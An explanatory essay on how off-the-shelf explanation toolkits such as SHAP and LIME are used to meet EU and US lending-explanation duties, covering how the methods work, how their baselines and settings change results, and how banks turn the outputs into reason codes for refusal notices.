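# How off-the-shelf explanation toolkits shape what regulators accept as adequate oversight

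## Explanation toolkits and the duties they are used to meet

An explanation toolkit is a ready-made software library, or a feature of a cloud service, that produces explanations of a machine-learning model's outputs. The best-known libraries, SHAP and LIME, are free. Developers use toolkits to find faults in their models. Firms also file the results as proof that they understand and oversee those models, and regulators then have to decide how far to accept the results as evidence.

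Suppose a bank's model puts a loan applicant's chance of default at 31%. The bank lends only below 20%, so it refuses her. An analyst runs the SHAP library on the case and gets a bar chart showing why the applicant's score differs from the average of 12%. Her debts add 11 points, a missed payment adds 9, a recent move adds 4, and her income subtracts 5. The analyst puts the chart in the model's file. Some months later, an examiner, who inspects the bank and judges its records and controls for the regulator, reads the file.

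Hardt, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* that, before Amazon launched its own explanation service, customers told it their developers were collecting screenshots by hand to show the factors behind a model's predictions. The screenshots were for risk and compliance teams, auditors and external regulators. A compliance team decides what a firm must do, and record, to meet a legal duty. Amazon was selling a replacement for this manual work and may have exaggerated how tedious it was, but it had little reason to invent the people the screenshots were for.

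### Kinds of explanation

The bank's chart is a *post hoc explanation*, because a separate method produced it after the fact by altering the model's inputs and observing the output. A person could read an explanation directly from an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough to follow, such as a decision tree with three questions about debt, income and missed payments.

The chart is also a *local* explanation, because it concerns one applicant. A *global* explanation describes the behaviour of the whole model, such as by showing that debt affects the score more than any other input across all applicants. Because the chart shows how much each input contributed to the refusal, it is a *feature attribution*. A *counterfactual explanation* instead gives the smallest change that would have altered the result: "with £3,000 less debt, you would have got the loan."

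The broader terms have no settled meanings. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "interpretability" to mean how far a person can understand a model's inner workings and "explainability" to mean how far a person can account for its output. They note that NIST, the US standards agency, takes the opposite view. Two firms that promise a supervisor an "interpretable" system can therefore mean different things.

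Different readers also need different explanations. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019), a paper from IBM Research, illustrates this with a loan example. A loan officer checking the model's recommendation would want to see similar past applicants. The refused applicant would want to know what she could change, and a bank executive would want a simpler model that approximates the original. Arya and colleagues wrote that a regulator will want to understand the system as a whole, to make sure it complies with the law. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues similarly hold that global explanations matter more to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter more to customers. On that view, the chart in the bank's file is more useful to the applicant than to the examiner reading it. An analyst can average thousands of such charts into a global picture, but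 a single chart is a poor guide to the model, because an input that decides one case may hardly matter in most others.

### The toolkits and their makers

The two oldest tools in common use came from the University of Washington. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near that case. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which explains an output using a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among the players who earned it. Neither tool began as a compliance product. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to help people decide whether to trust a prediction or a model, and one of their examples was a text classifier that had 94% accuracy but relied on stray words from message headers.

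The large technology companies followed with toolkits of their own, and they did have regulated customers in mind. Arya and colleagues released IBM's toolkit, AI Explainability 360, with eight methods, and the follow-up paper, *AI Explainability 360* (2021), lists ten. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) lists regulatory compliance among the uses of Microsoft's package. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's library for neural networks built with PyTorch, a popular programming framework. Google announced its cloud service in *Increasing transparency with Google Cloud Explainable AI* (Frey, 2019), a post by one of its directors. Microsoft announced an updated explanations dashboard for its Azure cloud in *Public preview* (2021).

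| Toolkit | Issuer | Date | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | University of Washington researchers | February 2016 | Local feature attribution |
| SHAP | University of Washington researchers | May 2017 | Local feature attribution, which users can aggregate |
| AI Explainability 360 | IBM | September 2019 | A mixed collection, including similar past cases and contrastive explanations |
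| InterpretML | Microsoft | September 2019 | Interpretable models, plus explainers for opaque ones |
| Explainable AI (now Vertex Explainable AI) | Google Cloud | November 2019 | Feature attribution; later also similar examples |
| Captum | Facebook | Paper of September 2020 | Feature attribution for neural networks |
| SageMaker Clarify | Amazon | December 2020 | SHAP attributions and measures of bias |
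| Azure explanations dashboard | Microsoft | Updated preview, February 2021 | Global and local explanations |

The listed toolkits are less varied than they appear. Amazon's service computes a version of SHAP. According to Microsoft, the interpretability component of Azure's current dashboard comes from InterpretML, which builds on the LIME and SHAP libraries. According to Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI*, all of Google's feature attribution methods are based on Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, though two of the three are designed for other kinds of model and compute their results differently. A firm that changes its cloud supplier may well still get explanations from the same family of methods.

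Amazon's Clarify service shows that explanation methods and records do not depend on a particular product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, closed Clarify to new customers from 30 July 2026. Its notice, *Clarify availability change*, directs users to the free SHAP library as "the same engine", and advises anyone who needs old outputs for regulatory audit trails to leave them in storage or archive them.

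Of the nine toolkits Arya and colleagues compared in 2019, eight produced local post hoc explanations and only four, including InterpretML, offered directly interpretable models. Nori and colleagues tested InterpretML's main interpretable model, the Explainable Boosting Machine, against four common methods on five data sets, scoring each on how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones (1 is perfect). Their model came first or joint first on four data sets. On the fifth, a credit-fraud set of about 285,000 records, it scored 0.975, against 0.981 for the best method. These results are not conclusive, because the model's makers ran the tests, on only five data sets and at default settings. They do suggest that a bank with ordinary tables of customer data should at least check whether it needs an opaque model before it buys a way to explain one.

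Vendors' documentation promotes regulatory use of the toolkits but also warns of their limits. AWS's *Model Explainability* offers explanations for "auditing and meeting regulatory requirements". Google Cloud's *Limitations of Vertex Explainable AI* warns that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is fair, unbiased or of sound quality, and tells users to examine the training data and evaluation results as well. This limit is serious because fairness and soundness are much of what an examiner wants to know about a lending model. The warning is on a separate web page, so an analyst who pastes a chart into a file can easily leave it out.

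### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's 2016 law on personal data, contains the older of the two sets of duties. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

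For years it was unclear what that phrase required. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that certain socio-demographic data had received equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the agency should disclose, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor.

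The judges instead held that the customer has a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. A system's complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. If the agency believes that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

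As a possible way to comply, the judges suggested telling the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, which SHAP's standard output does not supply. The bank's bar chart tells the applicant that her debts added 11 points, but not how much less debt would have got her the loan. The word "actually" in the ruling also matters here, because a post hoc explanation comes from a separate method and may not match the model's real decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put this first among the limits of such methods. An explanation that matches what the model computed is called *faithful*. The ruling makes faithfulness matter legally, at least on a natural reading, but the judges set out no technical test by which a firm could prove it. They also did not rule out feature attribution.

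The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes most systems for scoring people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the organisation must provide it.

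Neither these provisions nor the Court's ruling mentions a specific explanation method, such as SHAP or LIME, or even feature attribution as a category. Article 14 comes closest by referring to available tools, but it does not specify which ones to use. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies for detailed standards on both transparency and human oversight, and those standards could still specify a method.

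The duties also differ in who receives the explanation. Under Articles 15 and 86, and under the American rules on notices to refused borrowers, it goes to the affected person. Under Article 13 it goes to the organisation using the system, and under Article 14 to the human overseer. The regulator usually comes in later, to judge whether the firm met its duty to one of these recipients. A toolkit's chart is then attractive to both the firm and the regulator because it can be kept on file.

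### What a regulator may do with the output

A regulator can mention a toolkit, accept its output as evidence, or accept that output as sufficient. People who argue about toolkits and regulation often confuse the three, usually by overstating what the regulator has accepted.

An organisation commits itself to little by mentioning a toolkit. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that does not supervise firms, lists InterpretML in its online catalogue of AI tools, with SHAP and LIME among the techniques on the page. A vendor may quote the listing in its sales material, but the listing gives an examiner no reason to give more weight to a chart the toolkit produces.

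A regulator who accepts an explanation tool's output as evidence considers it alongside other material and may still find against the firm. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors took roughly this position in 2025. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' summary of its guidance, an insurer's use of a complex system could be conditional on also using tools such as Shapley values or LIME and taking their limitations into account. Where the risks are high or the tools fall short, the insurer could consider a simpler model instead.

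A chart is sufficient if the examiner who sees it asks nothing more about how the model reaches its results. Published guidance gives little indication of how often this happens. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a supervisor's verdict on whether a model is explainable may be "yes, to a certain extent", and that the threshold depends on the context and the assessor. The same chart might satisfy an examiner reviewing a marketing model but answer few of the questions about a model that sets a bank's capital. Examiners' decisions would be better evidence: what they asked for after seeing the chart, which findings they issued, and whether any firm got into trouble despite having one.

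### From availability to displacement

The larger worry about toolkits rests on a chain of claims, any one of which could be wrong. The first is that firms adopt these tools over other ways of understanding a model because they are free and easy to run. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, gives some support for the claim about adoption. It found that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods among the UK financial firms that responded. But it does not show that firms chose these methods for convenience. They may have tried the alternatives and found them worse.

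The next claim is that adoption shapes guidance and standards, as supervisors and standards committees write down what they already find in firms' files. The causation could easily run the other way. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, after the first paper on LIME and before the first on SHAP, and by 2019 Arya and colleagues were citing new regulations requiring explanations as a reason to build a toolkit. Regulators' demands may therefore have created the market for these tools. Causation could run in each direction at different times, so the order of events matters a lot in the histories of particular fields.

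The last claim, *displacement*, is that effort spent on toolkit explanations reduces effort spent on harder safety questions, above all how frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) will behave. This claim is the most consequential and the hardest to establish. A bank's compliance team and a frontier developer's safety researchers are mostly different people with different budgets, so compliance work at the bank does not by itself take resources from the researchers. Displacement can occur only if the two kinds of work compete for something they share, such as a regulator's staff, a standards committee's time, or legislators' willingness to believe that a problem still needs solving.

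## How SHAP and LIME produce an explanation, and what their settings decide

The bar chart in the bank's file divides up the gap of 19 percentage points between the applicant's 31% chance of default and the average of 12%. SHAP has a fixed rule for dividing the gap, but the analyst, or whoever wrote the example code the analyst copied, chose which average to compare the applicant with and what to substitute for an input when the tool treats it as unknown. LIME involves other choices, such as how similar another case must be to count as close. Any of these settings can change the main reason on the chart while the model, the applicant and the decision stay the same.

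### How SHAP divides a score

SHAP uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It treats the model's inputs as players who join a group one at a time. Suppose a simplified version of the bank's model uses only debts and missed payments. With neither known, its average output is 12%. Filling in only the applicant's debts raises the average to 20%, and filling in only her missed payment raises it to 16%. With both, it is 31%. Debts therefore add 8 percentage points if they join first and 15 if they join second, because the two inputs together raise the output by more than the sum of their separate effects. SHAP takes the mean, 11.5. The missed payment adds 4 or 11, so its share is 7.5. The two shares sum to 19, the full rise from 12% to 31%.

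For any number of inputs, the formula is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$\phi_i$ is the share of input $i$, $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $|F|$ is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every group of inputs $S$ that leaves out $i$, including the empty group. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others are unknown, so the square bracket is the amount that $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the proportion of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ (3! means 3 × 2 × 1). With two inputs, the fraction is always one half, which is why the example took a simple mean.

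Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up a share for each input, only SHAP's has all three of these properties. First, the shares and the average output sum to the model's output for the case, which they call local accuracy. Second, an input missing from the case gets a share of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its share does not fall.

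However, the proof takes $v$ as given. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the tool has to fill them in, and the proof does not specify what values to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the definition of $v$ as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

### Why exact values are expensive

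Each extra input doubles the number of groups in the sum. A model with $d$ inputs has $2^{d-1}$ groups to evaluate for each input (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*). That makes 512 groups for ten inputs, 524,288 for twenty and about 537 million for thirty. For each group, the tool must also run the model on many *background rows*, the records that supply values for the unknown inputs. An exact calculation becomes impractical for a bank's model with a few dozen inputs, let alone for a language model reading thousands of words.

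Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, avoids this by evaluating a sample of the groups and estimating the shares with a weighted regression. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the regression produce Shapley values. The weights are largest for groups that contain very few of the inputs or nearly all of them. Kernel SHAP is still slow. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain the predictions for 9,000 borrowers once, using 100 background rows and 1,024 groups.

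*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, a much faster method for models built from decision trees. A tree tests only a few inputs on the way to any one leaf (an end point that holds a score), so huge numbers of groups lead to the same leaf. TreeSHAP moves down the branches and tracks what proportion of all groups would reach each leaf, without listing the groups. It then adds up the results across trees, because the SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values.

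TreeSHAP's running time grows in proportion to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the largest number of leaves on any tree and $D$ the greatest depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves and a depth of 5, $TLD^2$ is 80,000, whether the bank holds 20 facts about each applicant or 200. TreeSHAP also removes one source of random variation, because it does not sample the groups.

### How LIME fits a local model

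For the bank's applicant, LIME would work as follows:

1. The tool makes several thousand altered copies of her record, with more debt in one and a different income in another, and runs the bank's model on each.
2. It weights each copy by its closeness to the real record. Ribeiro and colleagues used the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the distance from the real record and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls away. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts for 37% as much as an identical record, and a copy at twice that distance for about 2%.
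3. It fits a linear model to the bank's outputs, giving priority to the heavily weighted copies. The user can cap the number of inputs in the linear model, so that a person can take them all in.
4. It reports the coefficients of the linear model as the explanation.

The user either sets the kernel width, the number of copies and the cap, or keeps the library's defaults. Some defaults are easy to miss. For example, the LIME library sorts every continuous input into four bands unless the user turns this off, as Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. A coefficient then describes the effect of being in a band, such as the top quarter for debt. With banding off, the coefficient is a slope that describes how much the output changes when debt rises by one standard deviation.

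The kernel width is harder to defend, because LIME has no principled rule for choosing it. *Regional Explanations* (2026) tested two widths on a model trained with the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 loan applicants, and got different coefficients. A narrow width describes the model very close to the applicant, where it may be nearly linear, while a wide one averages over curves. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model curves sharply even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the linear model fits the altered copies. This check is worth doing but can miss problems, since in Patel's experiments the fit stayed almost constant while the coefficients changed.

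### Compared with whom?

SHAP's counterpart to the kernel width is the baseline, the case or population against which it compares the applicant. A made-up scoring model shows how much depends on it:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 1.0 × card utilisation (the percentage of her credit limit in use)

An applicant has an income of 40 and a utilisation of 50, so her score is −30. For a linear model whose inputs are treated as independent, the long formula reduces to one given by Lundberg and Lee, in which each input's share is its weight times the applicant's value minus the baseline mean. With all applicants as the baseline, income's share is 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10. The table gives the rest.

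| Baseline | Mean income | Mean utilisation | Mean score | Income's share | Utilisation's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 60 | 45 | −15 | −10 | −5 |
| Approved applicants | 65 | 30 | 2.5 | −12.5 | −20 |

Her income is the main reason for her low score when she is compared with all applicants, but her card use is the main reason when she is compared with approved applicants. Both rows are arithmetically correct, and each adds up to the gap it is meant to explain. A lender that has to tell her the main reason she was refused could honestly give either. She might respond to the first by looking for a better-paid job and to the second by paying off a card.

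I expect most refused applicants to care more about the comparison with people who got the loan, while a model developer checking for odd behaviour may prefer a comparison with the whole population.

A baseline of approved applicants may end up in the file without anyone having chosen it. According to Hwang and colleagues, the official SHAP tutorials widely use 100 background rows, and an analyst who follows them will probably draw those rows from the training data. A bank usually learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so the training data for a model that predicts default may consist mostly of approved borrowers.

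Neither row shows the applicant what would have got her the loan. If the bank lends at a score of zero or above, she needs 30 more points, which means cutting her utilisation from 50 to 20 or raising her income from 40 to 100. The SHAP calculation does not use this cut-off. With its banding off, LIME would recover the model's slopes for every applicant (0.5 and −1.0 before any rescaling). Those slopes help her work out what to change, but they do not show how she differs from other applicants. SHAP and LIME can therefore rank the same inputs differently without either being wrong.

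### Correlated inputs and protected traits

SHAP can fill in the unknown inputs from the baseline in two ways. *Interventional* (or marginal) SHAP chooses values without regard to the known inputs. *Conditional* SHAP uses values that tend to accompany the known ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods give the same result only when the inputs are independent, which they seldom are in lending data.

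Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores a second input, $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$ in the data. Both inputs average 0, and both are 10 in the case to be explained. The model's output in that case is therefore 10 above its average, and this is the difference to be divided between the two inputs.

Under the interventional definition, knowing only $x_2$ leaves $x_1$ at its average of 0, so $x_2$ adds nothing whether it joins first or second, and the attribution is (10, 0). Under the conditional definition, knowing that $x_2$ is 10 means $x_1$ must also be 10, so $x_2$ adds the full 10 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second. The same is true of $x_1$, so the attribution is (5, 5).

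Now let $x_2$ be the applicant's age and $x_1$ the length of her credit history, both measured in years above the average. Age is a protected trait in many discrimination laws. The interventional result, (10, 0), correctly shows that the model does not use age. But an auditor who saw only this result could miss that credit history is a perfect stand-in for age, and so clear a model that treats older and younger people exactly as if it used their age. The conditional result, (5, 5), reveals the link but gives age half the credit even though the model does not use it. The conditional result would be the same for a model that used age alone, so an auditor who saw only that result could not tell the two models apart. Whether either model is unlawful depends on the law and on the outcomes for each group.

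For most of SHAP's history, researchers have disagreed about which definition is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values using conditional expectations, then assumed independent inputs to make the calculation manageable. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that this shortcut was correct and the original definition was wrong, because dropping an input should mean intervening on it, as in an experiment. On their account, later attempts to improve SHAP by making it properly conditional made it worse.

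*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) found serious problems with both conditional and interventional values. Conditional values can credit an input that has no effect on the model, although some researchers welcome this as a way to expose indirect influence. Interventional values depend on running the model on combinations that do not occur in the data. In the example, the tool would test someone of average age with ten extra years of credit history, who by assumption does not exist. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposed a third definition, which separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. This comes closest to what a discrimination auditor wants to know, but the auditor has to supply a causal account of how the inputs influence one another, which people may dispute as much as the model.

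### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Twenty-one said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Most counted two explanations as disagreeing if they differed in the top inputs, the order of those inputs or the direction of their effects. Almost none compared the raw numbers, because they knew that LIME and SHAP use different scales.

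Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four data sets. One data set held the records of 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven inputs each. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. On images, however, LIME's and Kernel SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. When they asked practitioners and researchers how they settled disagreements, 86% of the answers amounted to either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

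Disagreement between two versions of SHAP is more worrying than disagreement between methods that measure different things. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) trained several models using 590,540 online card transactions, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. One model was an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. They explained its output on 200 transactions with both Kernel SHAP and Deep SHAP, a faster version that passes contributions back through the layers of a network. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.49. Both versions are meant to approximate Shapley values, so at least one was probably a poor approximation, unless they used different baselines.

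Uddin and Aziz also recalculated each model's explanations on 30 resamples of the data and scored the agreement between rankings from 0 to 1. TreeSHAP on XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, scored 0.99, and Deep SHAP on the LSTM scored 0.50. This comparison changes the model and the explainer together, so it cannot show which caused the difference, and it uses only one data set. It is still useful to a bank choosing a model, because the bank would be choosing an explainer along with it.

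### Disagreement between runs

Even a single version of SHAP can give different explanations of the same prediction. Hwang and colleagues kept the model and the case fixed and ran the explanation five times, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time. In one of their examples, a model confidently predicted that a loan applicant was a bad risk. The three highest-ranked inputs in one run were the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

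In their tests of one type of neural network, the top input differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs on a credit data set of 45,000 borrowers. On two much smaller data sets, the same type of network kept its usual top input in about 96–97% of runs. The shares barely changed in any of these tests, but several inputs had nearly equal shares, so a small change could reorder them. A chart with error bars would show these near-ties, which a list of "main reasons" leaves out.

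LIME tends to be noisier than SHAP. Patel trained a model to predict high incomes from American census data and explained its predictions for 120 people several times. At the settings used, LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent across repeats than Kernel SHAP. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) also found lower stability scores for LIME than for SHAP, and the scores varied with the model. On the German Credit data, LIME scored 0.79 with a random forest and 0.64 with LightGBM, another tree-based model.

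Patel's main experiment tested the effect of rounding people's ages into bands before the model receives them, a step in the data pipeline that an analyst might never think to record. Banding changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the predicted class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age moved by more than the usual random variation. The rankings hardly changed, and the top three inputs typically stayed the same, so this choice would matter little to a firm that reports only the leading reasons. Patel points out that the experiment cannot separate a change in the explanation from a change in what the model received.

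Retraining causes a different kind of instability. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it puts every input in order. For example, if income and debt-to-income ratio carry much the same information, two equally good models may rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same for both models must be wrong about one of them, unless it declares a tie. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

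One proposed remedy is to train at least 25 models, average their SHAP values and report ties where the data cannot separate two inputs. The result describes what the models have in common, which may suit a developer. It is less suitable for a refused applicant, because her refusal came from one particular model, and the European Court's ruling entitles her to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her data.

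### What an attribution cannot reveal about changes

People often misread a positive SHAP value as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. In the scoring example, income's share was −10 because the applicant earned less than average, even though more income always improves the score. With a linear model, a reader can recover the slope by dividing the share by the input's distance from the mean. In the example, −10 divided by −20 gives a slope of 0.5. No such calculation exists for a curved model.

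Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this into a general result. It covers methods that are *complete*, meaning here that the shares sum to the gap from the baseline, and *linear*, meaning that if each input has its own separate effect, its share depends on that effect alone. SHAP is both. Suppose someone uses the share to decide whether a model's output rises or falls as an input increases near a given case. Call the guaranteed success rate for rising models the sensitivity, and for falling models the specificity. A coin toss achieves 50% on each. The theorem states that

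$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so any gain on one kind of model costs at least as much on the other, exactly as with guessing.

The proof relies on SHAP's baseline, which includes people far from the applicant as well as those near her. Because SHAP averages over all of them, changing the model's behaviour only far from her can give the input any share. SHAP can therefore assign the input the same share in a model whose output rises with it near her and in one whose output falls. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to contain both, a condition that neural networks generally meet but linear models do not.

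The theorem concerns guarantees that must hold for every model in the family, so attributions might be more reliable on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets and compared the attributions with what happened when they changed the inputs. SHAP performed close to random guessing. LIME and other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as poorly as SHAP. The experiments did not cover tree models, so they are weaker evidence about banks that use them.

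Their alternative is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs and see how the output changes. A bank can do this for one applicant with little computation. It also produces the kind of counterfactual answer the European Court suggested, so the bank doesn't need a SHAP chart for that purpose.

### What a documented baseline fixes

Defenders of attribution can accept nearly all of these findings. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually wrong to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each follows from its own assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who reports an attribution also reports its assumptions. Caraker and colleagues similarly say that their theorem is not a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the values for each model.

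On this view, the bank should record the background rows, how it treated unknown inputs, the software version and the random seed (the number that determines the "random" draws). An examiner who repeats the calculation should then get the same chart. For the scoring example, this fully answers the charge of arbitrariness, provided the bank fixes the baseline before it sees the results and explains why that baseline suits the purpose. Auditors can check accounting figures even though those also depend on conventions.

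The reply is weaker against sampling noise, because a fixed seed reproduces one draw, even if that draw is unrepresentative. Summarising the background data as a few typical records makes repeated runs agree much better, but Hwang and colleagues found that it can also change the explanation. On the large credit data set, the top three inputs differed markedly from those obtained with the full background in 78% to 90% of comparisons. They acknowledge that a summarised background defines a different quantity, so the difference is not simply an error. A bank can use more background rows to reduce the noise, report the spread over several runs, or use TreeSHAP if it has a tree model.

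Documentation does not help when the bank retrains the model and the leading reason changes, or when an applicant wants to know what to do differently. It gives limited protection against bad faith, since firms can manipulate explanations to make a biased model look harmless. Even a perfectly reproducible chart may be of little use to the person overseeing the model, and only tests with human overseers can establish whether it is useful.

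An examiner can check whether the baseline matters in a particular file by asking the bank to rerun the chart with a different one. If the main reason stays the same, the choice of baseline was harmless in that case. If it changes from income to card use, the bank has to explain why it gave the applicant one reason and not the other.

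## How compliance teams turn a legal duty into a toolkit's output

If the bank in the opening example is American, it owes the applicant it refused an explanation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Congress created that duty in the 1970s, about forty years before SHAP existed. A bank that uses SHAP values to meet it is adapting them to an older requirement, and some of the most important steps happen outside the SHAP library.

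### What a refusal notice must contain

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, requires the bank to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The bank cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Even a true statement such as "Your risk was 31% and our limit is 20%" is therefore not a lawful reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, explains the rules in an official commentary. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the bank may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant would not see the connection, as with the age of her car. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help her. The bank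 does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short".

Under American law, a notice can be a bare list of the inputs that mattered most, which is close to what a feature attribution supplies. The law had in effect required feature attributions for decades before anyone sold software under that name. The European Court's standard is harder to meet with a list because it requires an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied.

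The list is still useful. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (2021) stresses that notices help people challenge decisions based on inaccurate data. An applicant who reads "bankruptcy" and has never been bankrupt knows that something is wrong with her record. She can catch such an error only if the notice names the input that the model used.

Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons and a blank space for others. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers, describes why lenders like such standard phrases, called *reason codes*. The codes reduce uncertainty about what regulators will accept, reveal little to competitors about how the lender assesses risk, and tend to be easier to read than a model's own labels for its inputs.

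### From scorecard points to SHAP values

A traditional credit scorecard awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways of picking reasons from such a scorecard. The bank can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among all applicants, or with the average among those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum. If an applicant gets 20 points for her debts and those at or slightly above the minimum average 38, she is 18 points short. The bank repeats the subtraction for every factor and reports the largest shortfalls.

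Interventional SHAP does the same subtraction when the model is a scorecard, because a scorecard's total is the sum of its points. The commentary's two methods use different baselines, and both are lawful even when they rank different reasons first.

This match gives a compliance team a good argument for SHAP, since the commentary also permits any method with "substantially similar" results. The argument weakens if the bank replaces its scorecard with a model in which inputs interact. In the earlier two-input example, the contribution of debts depended on whether they were added first or second. Debts therefore have no score of their own to compare with an average. SHAP gives them one by averaging their contribution over the possible orders. That may be a sensible extension of the official methods, but nobody can check whether the results are substantially similar, because the official methods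 cannot run on such a model.

### From SHAP values to reason codes

Lenders often automate the rest. A typical process, on Blattner and colleagues' account of the two main tasks and the grouping that lenders do between them, would run as follows:

1. The software calculates SHAP values for the refused applicant against the chosen baseline.
2. It ranks the inputs that raised her predicted risk.
3. It combines related inputs, such as several measures of late payment.
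4. It looks up each result in a table, written by the lender's staff, that pairs inputs with reason codes.
5. It prints up to four codes on the notice.

If the refusal came from a fixed rule separate from the bank's model, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy, the notice must name the bankruptcy. The model's SHAP values will not show this, because the rule is not part of the model.

Ranking the inputs is easy to get wrong. In the bank's chart, the applicant's income subtracted 5 points of risk, while her recent move added 4. Ranking by *raw* values, which keep the sign, puts her debts, the missed payment and the move in the top three. Ranking by *absolute* values, which ignore the sign, puts income third instead of the move. The notice would then give her income as a reason for the refusal, even though it had counted in her favour. Developers have good reason to use absolute values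 when they want to know which inputs a model relies on, and code written for that purpose can easily end up in a compliance process.

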